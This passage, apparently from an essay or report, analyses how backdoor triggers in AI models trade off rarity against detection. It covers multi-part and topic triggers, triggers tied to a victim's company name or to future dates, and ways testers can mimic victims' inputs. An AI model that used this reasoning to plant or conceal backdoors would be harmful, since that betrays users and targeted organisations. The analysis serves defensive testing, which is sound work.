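An attacker who chooses a rare trigger usually has to deliver it to the model, getting it past the rewriter within the limit on attempts. A common trigger will appear in ordinary inputs by chance, but testers are also more likely to come across it. A trigger that appears in one of every ten million inputs will probably get through a million random tests, yet a service that handles a billion inputs will still activate the backdoor about 100 times by accident. If testers ran ten times as many tests, the attacker would need a trigger ten times as rare to have the same odds of escaping detection. Accidental activations can be enough for an attacker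 who doesn't care who the victims are. But at a rate of one in ten million, a company that sends the model 50,000 inputs a year can expect one activation in about 200 years, so an attacker who wants to harm that company in particular has to deliver the trigger. Rewriting inputs and limiting attempts are most useful against this kind of targeted attack.

Attackers can make a trigger rarer by giving it several parts. *Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that activates only when several trigger words appear in different parts of the prompt, which makes it much less likely to activate by accident. But every part then has to survive rewriting, as in the example with five tokens. *Lethe* also describes backdoors triggered by a topic, such as Joe Biden. A topic survives rewriting easily, but testers are bound to bring it up.

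The trade-off does not hold when a condition is rare in tests but common for the victim. A company's name may be in every prompt its agent reads and in none of the testers' prompts. The same is true of next year's headlines, or the voice of someone the testers never recorded. Such a trigger is almost impossible to find by accident and takes no effort to deliver. The attacker's main problem is that similar inputs can also activate the backdoor. In Whisper, for instance, the backdoor aimed at the actress Naomi Watts also activated on 10.9% of clips from the speakers who sounded most like her.

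Testing also fails when testers see the behaviour but don't recognise it. A false transcript is obvious, but a subtle flaw in a program looks like any other mistake. If testers notice only one activation in 100, a million tests are as effective as 10,000 in which they notice every activation, so the attacker can use a trigger 100 times as common with the same risk of detection.

Testers can close some of this gap by making their tests look like the victim's work. They can set the clock forward, make up future headlines, and put the names of likely targets into their prompts. A large developer can afford to run 1,000 tests for each of 500 organisations, or 500,000 in total. A small company only needs to test for itself, using its own name and past tasks.
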